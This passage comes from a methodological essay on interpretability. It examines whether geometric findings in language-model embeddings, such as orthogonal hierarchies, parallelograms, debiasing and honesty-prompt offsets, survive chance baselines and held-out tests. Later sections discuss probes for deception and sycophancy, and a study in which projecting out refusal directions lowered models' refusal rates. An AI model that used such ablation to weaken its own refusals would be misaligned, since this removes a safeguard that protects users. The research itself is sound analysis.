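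Whitening sets the average squared cosine between Gemma-2B's token vectors if they have equal lengths, though it can't make them all orthogonal because there are 125 times as many tokens as dimensions. After whitening, the mean of yᵢyᵢᵀ over the vocabulary is the identity matrix, where yᵢ is the whitened vector for token i. The mean of (yᵢ · yⱼ)² over all pairs is then the trace of that matrix squared, which is d, the number of dimensions. The mean squared length is also d, so with equal lengths the mean squared cosine is d/d² = 1/d. The typical cosine in 2,048 dimensions is therefore 1/√2048, or about 0.022, whether the vocabulary is trained or random. Whitening doesn't set the cosine of any particular pair, so individual pairs can still show real structure.

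### Replies and controls

The plots are weak evidence for both sides. A commenter on the critics' post pointed out that the horizontal axis of the nonsense plot came from all the random words and the vertical axis from the first random category. The words in that category were therefore bound to land in the upper right. The original plot of animals and mammals was constructed the same way. The nonsense plot shows that the animal plot would have had the same pattern even if animal words lacked structure, but it doesn't show that they do lack it.

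Schluter had made a similar objection to two-dimensional pictures of word analogies. If a researcher applies PCA only to two groups of related words, such as countries and capitals, PCA will readily produce the expected picture as long as each group is clustered.

The case of joy and sadness was weaker than it looked because, as Park pointed out, the plot didn't use an estimated vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated from the critics' word lists, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the spread expected by chance. A positive value makes sense, because words for joy and sadness are all emotion words. Golechha and colleagues worried that if opposites are orthogonal, nobody can steer a model both ways along one direction. That applies to the separate vectors for joy and sadness, but the difference between them still gives a single direction with joy at one end and sadness at the other.

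Park also conceded that the first version of the paper lacked sufficient baselines. The published version has them.

| Output vectors | Words used for each category | Cosine of parent with child minus parent |
|---|---|---|
| Real | All | Near 0 |
| Real, with a random category as parent | All | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled among the words | All | Near 0 |
| Real | Separate random 70 per cent samples | Near 0 |
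| Shuffled among the words | Separate random 70 per cent samples | Around −0.2 |

The random-parent baseline, which Park and colleagues use to argue that high dimension alone can't explain the right angles, gives little evidence about meaning. Random vectors would also produce cosines far from 0 in this test. If a child vector c and an unrelated vector r have equal length and are at right angles, then (c − r) · r = −‖r‖², so the cosine between c − r and r is −0.71.

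With all words included, even the shuffled vectors produced right angles, which confirms the critics' point that set inclusion alone is enough to produce them. Sampling each category separately breaks the inclusion. For orthogonal random vectors and a parent category twice the size of its child, the averages of such samples should have a cosine of about −0.24, close to the result for the shuffled vectors. The cosine for the real vectors stayed near 0, so they share something that the shuffled ones lack.

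Words in the same category mostly share a common component. Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words and projected the remaining words onto it. On a scale where 1 means full membership, the held-out words averaged close to 1 with the real vectors and close to 0 with the shuffled ones. Sibling categories such as mammals and birds also had similar vectors, whereas shuffled siblings were nearly orthogonal. The clearest evidence of structure is therefore that the vectors of related categories are not orthogonal.

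Even the near-zero cosines for real vectors can partly reflect arithmetic. If category vectors are averages of their words' vectors and the children divide up all the parent's words, the products (child − parent) · parent average exactly 0 across the children, weighted by size. Then only how tightly the individual values cluster around 0 can count as a finding.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer an explanation for the structure that remains. Words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often, and the effect decays roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. They predicted from this alone that the main axes of variation should first separate broad branches, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. They found this pattern in word2vec and in Gemma-2B's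 output vectors, which matched the prediction much better than shuffled labels did. Vectors computed purely from the co-occurrence formula also came close to the right angles that Park and colleagues had reported. So the pattern doesn't require a hierarchy-specific mechanism in the model.

Nava and Wyart reached similar conclusions with and without whitening. The grouping of words into broad and fine categories seems to be a robust property of the vectors, but whether the angles are exactly right angles depends on the coordinates.

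### Whether whitened coordinates are better

Whitening reduced the embeddings' agreement with human judgements of meaning in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), which is evidence against using it to represent meaning more faithfully. The paper used survey ratings of 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind to cruel, and built a direction for each scale from ten pairs of antonyms. In the Gemma-3 models, the words' projections onto these directions had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with the ratings, and whitening lowered the average correlation by about 20 per cent.

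Kozlowski and colleagues think the loss occurs because whitening removes real overlaps in meaning. Many pairs of their directions had cosines of 0.1 to 0.3, and scales with more similar directions tended to have more strongly correlated human ratings (a correlation of 0.76). Whitening may instead amplify noise, since it stretches the directions with the least variance and ten antonym pairs give only a rough estimate. Either way, the result is evidence against treating whitened angles as the true ones.

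Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested whether whitening helps to carry concept directions from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening beat plain alignment in 50.3 per cent of cases. Applying the same amounts of stretching along random directions beat plain alignment in 51.0 per cent, and the difference between the two versions was not significant (p = 0.95). They conclude that the specific directions of the causal inner product added nothing. But since both versions beat plain alignment only about half the time, the test mainly shows that whitening isn't useful for this task.

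### How large a cosine chance produces

Researchers need to know what cosine to expect by chance before they can judge a measured one. Suppose v is a fixed direction and u is a random unit vector in d dimensions, with all directions equally likely. If we rotate the space so that v is the first axis, their cosine is the first entry of u. The squares of the d entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine has a mean of 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d, which is 0.022 for 2,048 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096.

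This assumes that all directions are equally likely, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose that two independent vectors have mean 0 and variance λᵢ along direction i. Their dot product then has variance Σλᵢ², and their squared lengths average Σλᵢ. The standard deviation of the cosine is roughly √(Σλᵢ²)/Σλᵢ, which equals 1/√d_eff for an effective dimension of

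d_eff = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The table applies this to a space of 2,048 dimensions in which ten directions have more variance than the rest.

| Variance of the ten directions, relative to the others | Share of total variance | Effective dimension | Chance spread of the cosine | A cosine of 0.2, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2,048 | 0.022 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 4.7% | 1,505 | 0.026 | 7.8 |
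| 30 | 12.8% | 495 | 0.045 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 32.9% | 90 | 0.105 | 1.9 |

In the last row, ten directions out of 2,048 are enough to make a cosine of 0.2 unremarkable. The wider range is usually the relevant one for safety research, because a difference of means computed from randomly assigned labels varies most in the directions in which the activations vary most. Rerunning the analysis with shuffled labels measures this range directly.

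Results from Acharya and colleagues show how much the baseline matters in real models. They measured whether concept directions lie mainly where a model's output vectors vary little, using a score that is negative if they do. The score was negative in all 17 models and averaged −0.28. But random directions also scored between −0.16 and −0.28, because a few directions account for much of the variance but only a small part of a random vector's length. Concept directions scored only 0.08 lower on average than random directions in the same model, and only 13 of the 17 models showed the effect after this comparison.

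### Harmfulness, refusal and independence

Suppose a researcher computes one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it, and finds a cosine of 0.02. This result is consistent with the model representing harm and refusal independently, but it is not much evidence for that, because unrelated directions typically have a cosine of that size and whitening pushes the average pair towards it.

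Park and colleagues' theorems can't fill the gap, because they cover only the last layer and define concepts by sets of output words. Golechha and colleagues note that it is unclear how to define truthfulness or sycophancy this way.

Two probes can be perpendicular and still give correlated readings. If the activations have equal variance along two perpendicular axes and a correlation of 0.8 between them, a probe's reading on one axis predicts most of the variance in the reading on the other. If the researcher whitens the activations and converts both probes to the new coordinates, the cosine between the probes equals the correlation between their readings. But the researcher can compute that correlation directly, and it holds only for the prompts in the dataset. In a dataset where the model refuses every harmful request, the readings of a harmfulness probe and a refusal probe will be correlated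 even if the model computes harmfulness and refusal separately.

A large cosine can also be misleading. Suppose a researcher computes two directions by taking the average activation for each of two groups of prompts and subtracting the average for the same set of ordinary requests. If the three averages are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.5. The researcher might take this for a shared mechanism when it comes from the shared comparison group.

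Harm and refusal are independent in the sense that matters for safety if changing one in the model leaves the other alone. To test this, the researcher has to steer along one direction and measure both. Kozlowski and colleagues moved word vectors along one scale and had the model judge the words on another. For example, they moved "winter" towards "beautiful" and checked whether the model also judged it more kind. The side effects grew with the cosine between the two scales, reaching about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales in the smallest model. A low cosine is therefore a reason to expect small side effects, at least for single words at the input, but later layers could still compute refusal from harmfulness.

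Normalising or whitening is much less likely to undermine claims about detection than claims about geometry. Yao and colleagues describe the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Stretching the space can overturn a claim about angles, but not a claim that a probe can read off a concept, because applying the matching transformation to the probe gives identical scores. Whitening does change the direction given by a difference of means, and researchers building deception probes also have to choose whether to whiten. Centring can matter too, particularly for unsupervised truth probes. But researchers can use held-out data to test whether either step improved the probe.

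The test data have to be held out for the same mathematical reason that the nonsense hierarchies worked. When there are no more training examples than dimensions, whitening makes linearly independent activations orthogonal. The sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones then separates the two classes perfectly, whatever the labels. A probe trained on 500 prompts in 4,096 dimensions can fit random labels without error, but its AUROC on new prompts would be about 0.5. High dimension makes a near-zero cosine likely by default, but not a high held-out AUROC, which has to come from the concept or from a confound also present in the test data.

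## Does removing nuisance directions uncover structure or manufacture it?

Whitening rescales every direction at once. Researchers often instead delete only the directions they consider irrelevant, such as those for word length or prompt format. This can reveal a pattern that those directions obscured. But deletion can also create the expected pattern if researchers use that pattern's labels to choose which directions to delete.

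### A search for parallelograms

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched a small open model, Gemma-2-2b, for what they call crystals, sets of four points that form a parallelogram or a trapezoid. Man, woman, king and queen would ideally form a parallelogram, while a trapezoid needs only one pair of parallel sides. They began with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of vectors, many of which match a recognisable concept. They subtracted every feature vector from every other and clustered the differences, expecting each cluster to correspond to one relation, but found mostly noise.

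To find out why, they examined the model's activations for word pairs with a known relation, such as Austria and Vienna. Even these were usually far from forming parallelograms or trapezoids. At layer 0, the direction in which the offsets varied most tracked the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern", and this distorted the quadrilateral formed by the four words' activations.

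Li and colleagues then removed such "distractor" dimensions with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which works as follows:

1. Compute the offset x for each word pair and group the offsets by relation. Let m_k be the average of group k, n_k its size and m the overall average.
2. Measure the scatter within groups, S_W = Σ_k Σ_(x in k) (x − m_k)(x − m_k)ᵀ.
3. Measure the scatter between groups, S_B = Σ_k n_k (m_k − m)(m_k − m)ᵀ.
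4. Find the directions v with the largest ratio vᵀS_B v / vᵀS_W v, and project all offsets onto the best few.

Li and colleagues found that removing distractor directions made the clusters much tighter and the parallelograms and trapezoids much clearer. They concluded that distractors can hide geometric structure that already exists.

LDA removes more than the phrase "projecting out distractors" suggests. With ten relations, the group averages differ from the overall average in at most nine directions, so LDA keeps at most nine of Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions and discards the rest. To remove a word-length direction, a researcher could fit one vector to word lengths without using the relation labels. LDA fits up to nine vectors, or about 20,700 numbers, to those labels.

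The improvement is also close to what LDA optimises. Small scatter within groups means that offsets of the same relation are nearly equal, and two equal offsets are opposite sides of a parallelogram. Better parallelograms among the pairs used for fitting are therefore weak evidence that LDA uncovered existing structure. Held-out pairs are more informative.

Li and colleagues report neither a held-out test nor a shuffled-label control for this step. They used both checks elsewhere in the paper, for "lobes", which are groups of features that tend to be active in the same documents. They trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its vector and tested it on a held-out 20 per cent of features. Their results were 954 standard deviations above a baseline with shuffled cluster labels and 74 above one with random feature vectors. The lobes therefore have much stronger support than the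 parallelograms. The 2025 journal version is slightly more cautious about the parallelograms, concluding that removing distractors "may" reveal them.

### Why random groups collapse too

Suppose a researcher wants a direction w and a constant b such that w · x_i + b = y_i for every offset x_i, where the y_i can be any numbers, such as 1 for the offsets in one group and 0 for the rest. With n offsets in d dimensions, this gives n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. If the offsets are in general position, a solution exists whenever n ≤ d + 1. With the 1 and 0 values, projecting onto w then sends each group to a single point.

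Statisticians call this complete data piling. In *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, Carmichael and Marron (2017) attribute the result to a 2010 paper by Ahn and Marron. They explain that the scatter within groups falls to zero along such a direction, so the ratio LDA tries to maximise has no finite maximum.

With 500 offsets in 2,304 dimensions, drawn from ten relations with 50 word pairs each, each projection direction has to satisfy 500 equations in 2,305 unknowns. Nine directions are enough to collapse each relation's offsets to a single point, with a different point for each relation. There are about 10⁴⁸⁹ ways to assign the ten labels at random, 50 offsets to each, and every assignment has a projection that collapses its groups just as perfectly. If Austria–Vienna and big–bigger happen to get the same label, the four words form an exact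 parallelogram after projection.

General position here means no offset is fixed by the others. Reusing words across pairs can break this condition. For example, the offset from Austria to Bern is the sum of the offsets from Austria to Vienna and from Vienna to Bern. The condition normally holds when no word appears in more than one pair.

With more than 2,305 offsets, a perfect fit is no longer guaranteed, but the inflation shrinks slowly as offsets are added. When the two groups are the same size, LDA gives the same direction as an ordinary least-squares fit to the labels. If the labels are random, that fit explains a fraction h = d/(n − 1) of their variance on average. The group means are then 2√(h/(1 − h)) within-group standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about Φ(√(2h/(1 − h))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows the results for random labels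 in 2,304 dimensions.

| Number of offsets | Label variance explained | AUROC on the same offsets | AUROC on new offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 77% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 46% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 50,000 | 5% | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Biologists have run into the same problem because they often measure thousands of genes in a few dozen samples. In *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020) tested a related method that looks for directions that have high covariance with the labels. They gave it random points with random labels and raised the number of dimensions from half the number of points to 200 times as many. The two groups looked more and more separate in the plots. But the error rates in cross-validation, which tests each part of the data using a model fitted to the rest, were 0.53, 0.53, 0.50 and 0.48,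 no better than guessing.

Labels can be meaningful even when the fitted points collapse perfectly. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) discusses directions along which new data from each class also pile up, in a setting where the number of dimensions grows while the number of samples stays fixed. Classification of new data can then become nearly perfect. A researcher can't tell from the fitted points alone whether the collapse will carry over to new data.

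One result in the Gemma study suggests that LDA found real structure. Li and colleagues found that LDA separated the relations more easily in middle layers, such as layer 12. With random labels, LDA should do about equally well at every layer, because its success depends mainly on the number of offsets and dimensions. Some of the advantage at layer 12 therefore probably comes from the relations themselves. Some could also come from words that end in the same token, which are harder to separate at layer 0 because their vectors there are identical.

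Fitting LDA on half the pairs of each relation and measuring the held-out half would show whether each relation has a consistent offset in some subspace. But Li and colleagues call the distractors "global", which implies that they obscure relations in general. If word length does this, a projection fitted on nine relations should also make the offsets in a held-out tenth more consistent.

### Flat pictures of clustered words

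Pictures of word analogies usually show two groups of words in a plane, with nearly parallel lines connecting the members of each pair. Schluter notes that if PCA is run on the whole vocabulary, the resulting plane has no particular connection to the relation, and a line between two related words could be almost perpendicular to the plane.

If PCA runs only on the two groups, clustering alone is enough to produce the picture, as a simple model shows. In this model, ten countries and ten capitals lie in a high-dimensional space, with the centres of the two groups 1 unit apart. Each word also has its own component, of length √2 and orthogonal to everything else. The offset from any country to any capital has a squared length of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and two offsets with no word in common have a dot product of 1. The angle between them is therefore 78 degrees, and their cosine is 0.2, close to the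 average that Fournier and colleagues measured for relations such as capitals.

PCA mostly aligns its first component with the line between the two centres, because that is the only variation the words share. In the plot, each connecting line covers 1.18 units horizontally and typically 0.45 vertically, so it tilts by only about 21 degrees. The other dimensions, which hold most of the disagreement between the offsets, are not in the picture. And since the model contains no link between a country and its own capital, connecting France to Beijing and China to Paris gives lines that are just as level. (In real data, the lines may tilt more, because the second component follows the largest variation that remains.)

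A simple check on any such plot is therefore to draw the lines between deliberately mismatched pairs. Schluter illustrates the underlying point by imagining a swap of word vectors within one cluster, such as the words for people from different countries. The swap destroys the analogies but leaves the average similarity within the cluster unchanged.

PCA is even riskier when it uses labels to compute group averages. *An Exploration of Pathologies of Multilevel Principal Components Analysis*, a study of statistical models of shape, tested a version of PCA that analyzes variation between groups separately. This method concentrated random sampling differences from all the variables into a few components and "falsely gave an impression of strong differences" between groups that did not differ. The effect shrank as the groups got larger.

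### When a nuisance really does hide a relation

The case for removal is still good. Suppose the offset from a country to its capital has two entries, one for the relation and one for the change in the number of letters. "Bamako" has two more letters than "Mali", and "Bern" has seven fewer than "Switzerland". If the relation contributes 2 to each offset, the offsets are (2, 2) and (2, −7), and their cosine is −0.49. A researcher would conclude that the pairs have nothing in common, or even that their offsets point in roughly opposite directions. Removing the second entry raises the cosine to 1.

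Whether length is a nuisance depends on the relation being studied. For "cow" and "cows", the extra letter is part of what the researcher is looking for. Feucht and colleagues found this dependence when they did word arithmetic with Llama-2-7b activations. Transforming the activations with attention heads that copy word meanings helped with relations such as countries and their capitals. Heads that copy exact tokens did better for spelling changes, such as "code" to "coding". Plural nouns worked with either set of heads, but plural verbs worked only with the token-copying heads.

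Feucht and colleagues' improvement from 47 to 80 per cent is also better evidence of hidden structure than the LDA result, because the relation labels did not determine the transformation. An earlier study had selected the attention heads by how they copy text, and the transformation came from the model's weights. Summing all the attention heads worked less well for most relations, so the choice of transformation mattered. Feucht and colleagues also cut the transformation from 4,096 dimensions to 256 without losing accuracy, which fits their view that the other dimensions mainly interfere. They picked the best layer for each task, which may have raised the scores a little, but choosing a layer gives far less freedom than fitting thousands of numbers.

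Another way to avoid using the labels is to estimate the nuisance from separate text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging the activations on stories about each emotion and subtracting the average across all emotions. These vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. The researchers therefore ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the principal components that accounted for half of the variance in its activations, and projected those components out of the emotion vectors.

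The neutral transcripts have no emotion labels to fit, so this procedure can't construct a separation between joy and anger the way LDA could. It might still delete any part of an emotion that lies along a common direction in neutral text. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the projection reduced token-to-token fluctuations, but that their qualitative findings also held with the raw vectors, so the cleaning is unlikely to have produced those findings.

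*Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of legal simulations, used the same technique with 250 neutral stories and tested the directions on 40 held-out stories for each of 23 emotions. The correct emotion ranked 3.9 on average, compared with 12 for guessing. The directions therefore distinguish the emotions in new stories, but a comparison with guessing doesn't show how much the cleaning contributed. Measuring that would require running the same test on the uncleaned directions.

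### Cleaning a safety direction

In a 2026 forum post, an independent researcher applied a similar idea to refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researcher tested whether projecting a direction out of a model's activations would reduce the behaviour it was supposed to represent. The plain direction was the difference of means. For the cleaned version, the researcher removed the strongest component of the variation within classes before recomputing the difference of means. The researcher calls this whitening, though it deletes one component and doesn't equalise the variance in all directions.

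If cleaning only removes a component p from the difference of means v, it removes a share 1 − c² of v's squared length, where c is the cosine between v and the cleaned direction.

| Model and behaviour | Cosine between plain and cleaned direction | Share of the plain direction deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, sycophancy | 1.00 | about 0% |
| Llama-3, refusal | at least 0.92 | at most 15% |
| Gemma-2, refusal | 0.54 | 71% |
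| Mistral-7B, refusal | 0.12 | 99% |

In Gemma-2, projecting out the plain direction raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, when it should have lowered it. Projecting out the cleaned direction lowered the rate by 17 points. The researcher argues that the difference of means combines the direction the model uses with a confound, such as formality or sentence length, that varies a lot within each class and also differs between the classes. When the confound dominates, projecting out the combined direction mostly removes the confound, so the model still refuses.

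This result is harder to attribute to overfitting than tidier parallelograms are, because the cleaning removed only one component, chosen for its variance rather than for how well it separated the classes. The researcher then measured how often the model refused, which is a separate outcome from class separation. In Mistral-7B, the plain direction detected refusal no better than chance (AUROC 0.49), so changing it risked little.

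Removing nuisance directions doesn't always help. For refusal in Llama-3, the plain direction already worked, and cleaning it slightly weakened the effect. Logistic regression can cancel a nuisance without a separate cleaning step. Its direction reduced refusal in Gemma-2 but had no effect on sycophancy in Llama-3, where the plain difference of means worked.

The evidence also covers only two behaviours and 22 test cases. The researcher proposes using the plain direction if the cosine is at least 0.80 and the cleaned one otherwise. This rule selected a direction that changed the behaviour in 17 cases and correctly gave a warning in the other five, but the threshold came from the same data. Any threshold between 0.55 and 0.92 would have led to the same choices, so these cases can't show where it should be set for a new model or behaviour.

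### What a deleted direction leaves behind

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a concept is gone because they have deleted its direction. In the best-known example, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tried to remove gender stereotypes from word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They computed the first principal component of the differences between ten word pairs, such as she–he and woman–man. This component, the gender direction g, accounted for most of the variance. As a baseline, they ran PCA on ten random vectors 1,000 times and found no comparably dominant component, so g passed a test for chance structure.

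They then projected g out of the vector of each word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled the result to length 1. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both. Their main measure of bias is the average size of a neutral word's cosine with g. It falls to zero after this procedure because it only measures bias along g, which they had just removed from those words.

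Most of the similarity between neutral words lies elsewhere. The dot product of two word vectors is

w · v = w_⊥ · v_⊥ + (w · g)(v · g)

where w_⊥ and v_⊥ are the parts at right angles to g. For 327 occupations, the average size of the cosine with g was 0.08 before the change. Two words with that value lose only 0.0064 from their dot product, and even two words with a cosine of 0.3 lose only 0.09. "Nurse" therefore stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver" after the projection.

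In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much information about gender remains in word vectors after debiasing. They labelled words as male or female by their original projection onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then tried to recover the labels from the debiased vectors.

| Test | Original vectors | After the projection |
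|---|---|---|
| Agreement of two automatic clusters with the labels, 1,000 most biased words | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy of a classifier on 4,000 held-out words | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation of original bias with the share of male-biased neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 |
| The same correlation, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 |

The classifier learned from 1,000 other words, so its accuracy isn't an artifact of fitting. It could predict the deleted coordinate from the remaining ones because they are correlated with it. The words in the first two tests were the most strongly biased in the vocabulary, and the scores would probably be lower for typical words. The classifier was nonlinear, so the result doesn't show that another single direction would do as well. A second set of vectors, trained from the start to confine gender to one coordinate, removed gender no more successfully, and the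 classifier still reached 96.53 per cent accuracy with that coordinate left out.

Bolukbasi and colleagues anticipated part of this. They called it indirect bias and gave the example that "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football". They also cautioned that two words with the same gender association, such as "mathematician" and "geometry", can be similar for legitimate reasons, so some of what the classifier used may not be stereotypes. But a program that screens job applications could learn to favour one group of words over the other even if nothing remains along the gender direction.

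The same reasoning applies to a deception direction u in a language model. After the researcher projects u out of the activations at a layer, a probe that uses u reads exactly 0 for every input at that layer. This follows from the algebra, so it is not evidence about whether the model still represents deception. To test that, the researcher could train a new probe on the altered activations and evaluate it on held-out examples.

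*Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction doesn't test whether a model needs the information the direction carries. A drop in performance is also ambiguous, because deleting any high-variance direction might do damage. The study therefore compares each deletion with deletions of random directions whose variance is within 20 per cent of the probe's. Deleting one direction accounted for the whole drop in accuracy when models had to track whether a count was odd or even, but several had to be deleted in some early layers when models had to track nested brackets.

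## What regularity remained once the analogy test was repaired?

Word vectors could encode "capital of" as a direction even though analogy scores are poor evidence for it. Fournier and colleagues found that, besides the similarity within pairs, the score mixes two properties of the offsets: how closely a relation's offsets all point the same way, and whether correctly matched pairs have more parallel offsets than mismatched ones. The test was meant to measure only the second property, so they built a new measure for that alone.

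### Offset concentration and pairing consistency

The offset concentration score is the mean cosine between the offsets of one relation. For N word pairs, scale each offset to length 1, so that o_i = (a*_i − a_i) / ‖a*_i − a_i‖. The score is then

OCS = (1 / N(N − 1)) Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) o_i · o_j

The score is 1 if all the offsets are parallel and about 0 if they are unrelated. But a positive score doesn't show that the vectors encode the relation. In the earlier model of ten countries and ten capitals, clustering alone gave the offsets a cosine of 0.2, even for mismatched pairs such as France and Beijing.

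To say that the vectors encode "capital of", Fournier and colleagues require more. Moving from France in the common direction should lead to Paris, or at least pass closer to Paris than to Beijing. Their pairing consistency score tests for this in four steps:

1. Compute the cosines between all the true offsets of a relation.
2. Keep the start words in place, shuffle the end words so that no true pair remains, and compute the cosines between the new offsets.
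3. Calculate the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random cosine from the true set is higher than a random one from the shuffled set.
4. Repeat this for 50 shuffles and average the results.

A score of 0.5 means the true offsets are no more parallel than the re-paired ones. The score would be 0.5 in the model of countries and capitals, even though the offset concentration there is 0.2.

### What the random baselines showed

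Fournier and colleagues applied both measures to the word2vec news vectors, using the BATS relations. They also built several kinds of word sets that could not have a consistent pairing, with ten versions of each. One kind kept a relation's words but randomly reassigned the end words. Another combined the start words from one relation with the end words from a different one, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs. The rest replaced the start words, the end words or both with random words.

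| Measure and word pairs | Inflections | Derived words | World knowledge | Dictionary relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration, real pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Concentration, re-paired within a relation | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Concentration, mismatched relations of the same type | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Concentration, mismatched relations of different types | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.223 | 0.134 |
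| Concentration, random start words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |
| Concentration, random end words | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.137 | 0.059 |
| Consistency, real pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| Consistency, every baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When both words were random, the concentration was 0.000, so the vectors don't produce parallel offsets by default. But clustering on just one side of the pairs was enough to raise it. For world knowledge, random start words gave a higher concentration (0.204) than the real pairs (0.198), and mismatched relations gave a higher one still (0.260), although nothing connects the words in each pair. Fournier and colleagues suggest that mismatched categories may lie further apart, which would make the gap between them a larger part of every offset.

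The same baselines had a pairing consistency of 0.50, as expected. Real inflections scored 0.851, which is strong evidence of a regularity that clustering can't explain. World knowledge scored only 0.559. If the cosines were normally distributed, the true and re-paired sets would be about 1.5 standard deviations apart for inflections and 0.2 for world knowledge. Random re-pairing also preserved 86 per cent of the concentration for world knowledge, but only 38 per cent for inflections. Most of the apparent parallelism between France–Paris and China–Beijing therefore comes from countries and capitals being two different kinds of word.

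### How much of the original claim survives

The repaired measure changes which vectors and which relations look best. Numberbatch, whose embeddings draw on a database of common-sense facts, answered 36 per cent of the inflection questions on the standard test, against 69 per cent for word2vec, but its pairing consistency was higher (0.924 against 0.851). GloVe did better on world knowledge than on derived words in the standard test (28 against 17 per cent), but its pairing consistency was lower for world knowledge (0.623 against 0.710). For the input vectors of GPT-2, an early language model, pairing consistency for world knowledge was 0.513, barely above chance.

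A regularity can also be above chance but too weak to use. Montalvão found that the offset supplied 1.9 bits of information about the answer for BATS inflections. For dictionary relations it supplied a negative amount, even though their pairing consistency is slightly above the chance level of 0.5.

Fournier and Dunbar tested one explanation of the regularity. Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales had argued that analogies work when two pairs of words act as paraphrases, so that "king" and "woman" together occur in much the same contexts as "man" and "queen" together. Fournier and Dunbar ranked about 100 million possible word pairs by how well they met this condition, and the correct pair for an analogy typically ranked in the millions. This is evidence against their explanation, but the regularity itself remains.

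A short calculation shows what pairing consistency depends on. Shuffling the end words doesn't change the sum of the offsets, because that sum is always the total of the end vectors minus the total of the start vectors. Call it T, and write d_i for the offsets before scaling. Then

Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) d_i · d_j = ‖T‖² − Σ_i ‖d_i‖²

Since T stays the same, the true offsets have a higher average dot product than the re-paired ones exactly when their mean squared length is smaller. In other words, Paris has to be closer to France than other capitals are. Dividing by the lengths to get cosines widens the gap if the two groups of words have different averages. This fits Fournier and colleagues' observation that relations with more similar word pairs also have higher pairing consistency.

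The repaired score still depends on similarity within pairs, but it compares that similarity with a baseline. The remaining regularity combines a shift between two kinds of word with something specific that each word shares with its partner. This is a real finding for word vectors, because nobody designed the training procedure to place Paris near France.

### The same score on honest and dishonest prompts

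Researchers looking for an honesty direction also use pairs of prompts in which the same statement follows an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual wording, in which one prompt begins "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive".

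It would be easy to compute a pairing consistency score for these activations, by comparing true offsets with offsets between an honest prompt about whales and a dishonest one about something else. The score would almost certainly be high, as a simple model shows. Suppose that the activation for statement i is

h_i⁺ = c_i + u/2 + n_i⁺ after the honest instruction, and

h_i⁻ = c_i − u/2 + n_i⁻ after the dishonest one,

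where c_i is the content of the statement, u is a shift that is the same for all statements, and the n terms are noise. The content cancels in a true offset, which leaves u plus noise. In a re-paired offset, made from the honest activation of statement j and the dishonest activation of statement i, the difference c_j − c_i remains.

Let u have length 1, let the noise in each offset have a squared length of 0.25, and let two statements differ in content by a squared length of 4. If the noise and the content differences are unrelated to u and to each other, only u contributes to the average dot product between two offsets. The typical cosines are then

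true offsets: 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80

re-paired offsets: 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 4) = 0.19

The calculation leaves out the few re-paired offsets that share a statement. The table gives the same calculation for smaller shifts, with the noise and the content differences spread evenly over 100 dimensions.

| Length of the shift u | Cosine, true offsets | Cosine, re-paired offsets | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
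| 1 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Even a shift whose squared length is less than 2 per cent of that of the content differences scores 0.91, higher than word2vec's score for inflections. The formulas also depend on u only through its length. Suppose u is the sum of an honesty component of length 0.6 and a perpendicular component of length 0.8 that reflects the instruction's wording. Its length is then 1, and the cosines would be the same for any u of length 1, whether it were entirely honesty or entirely wording.

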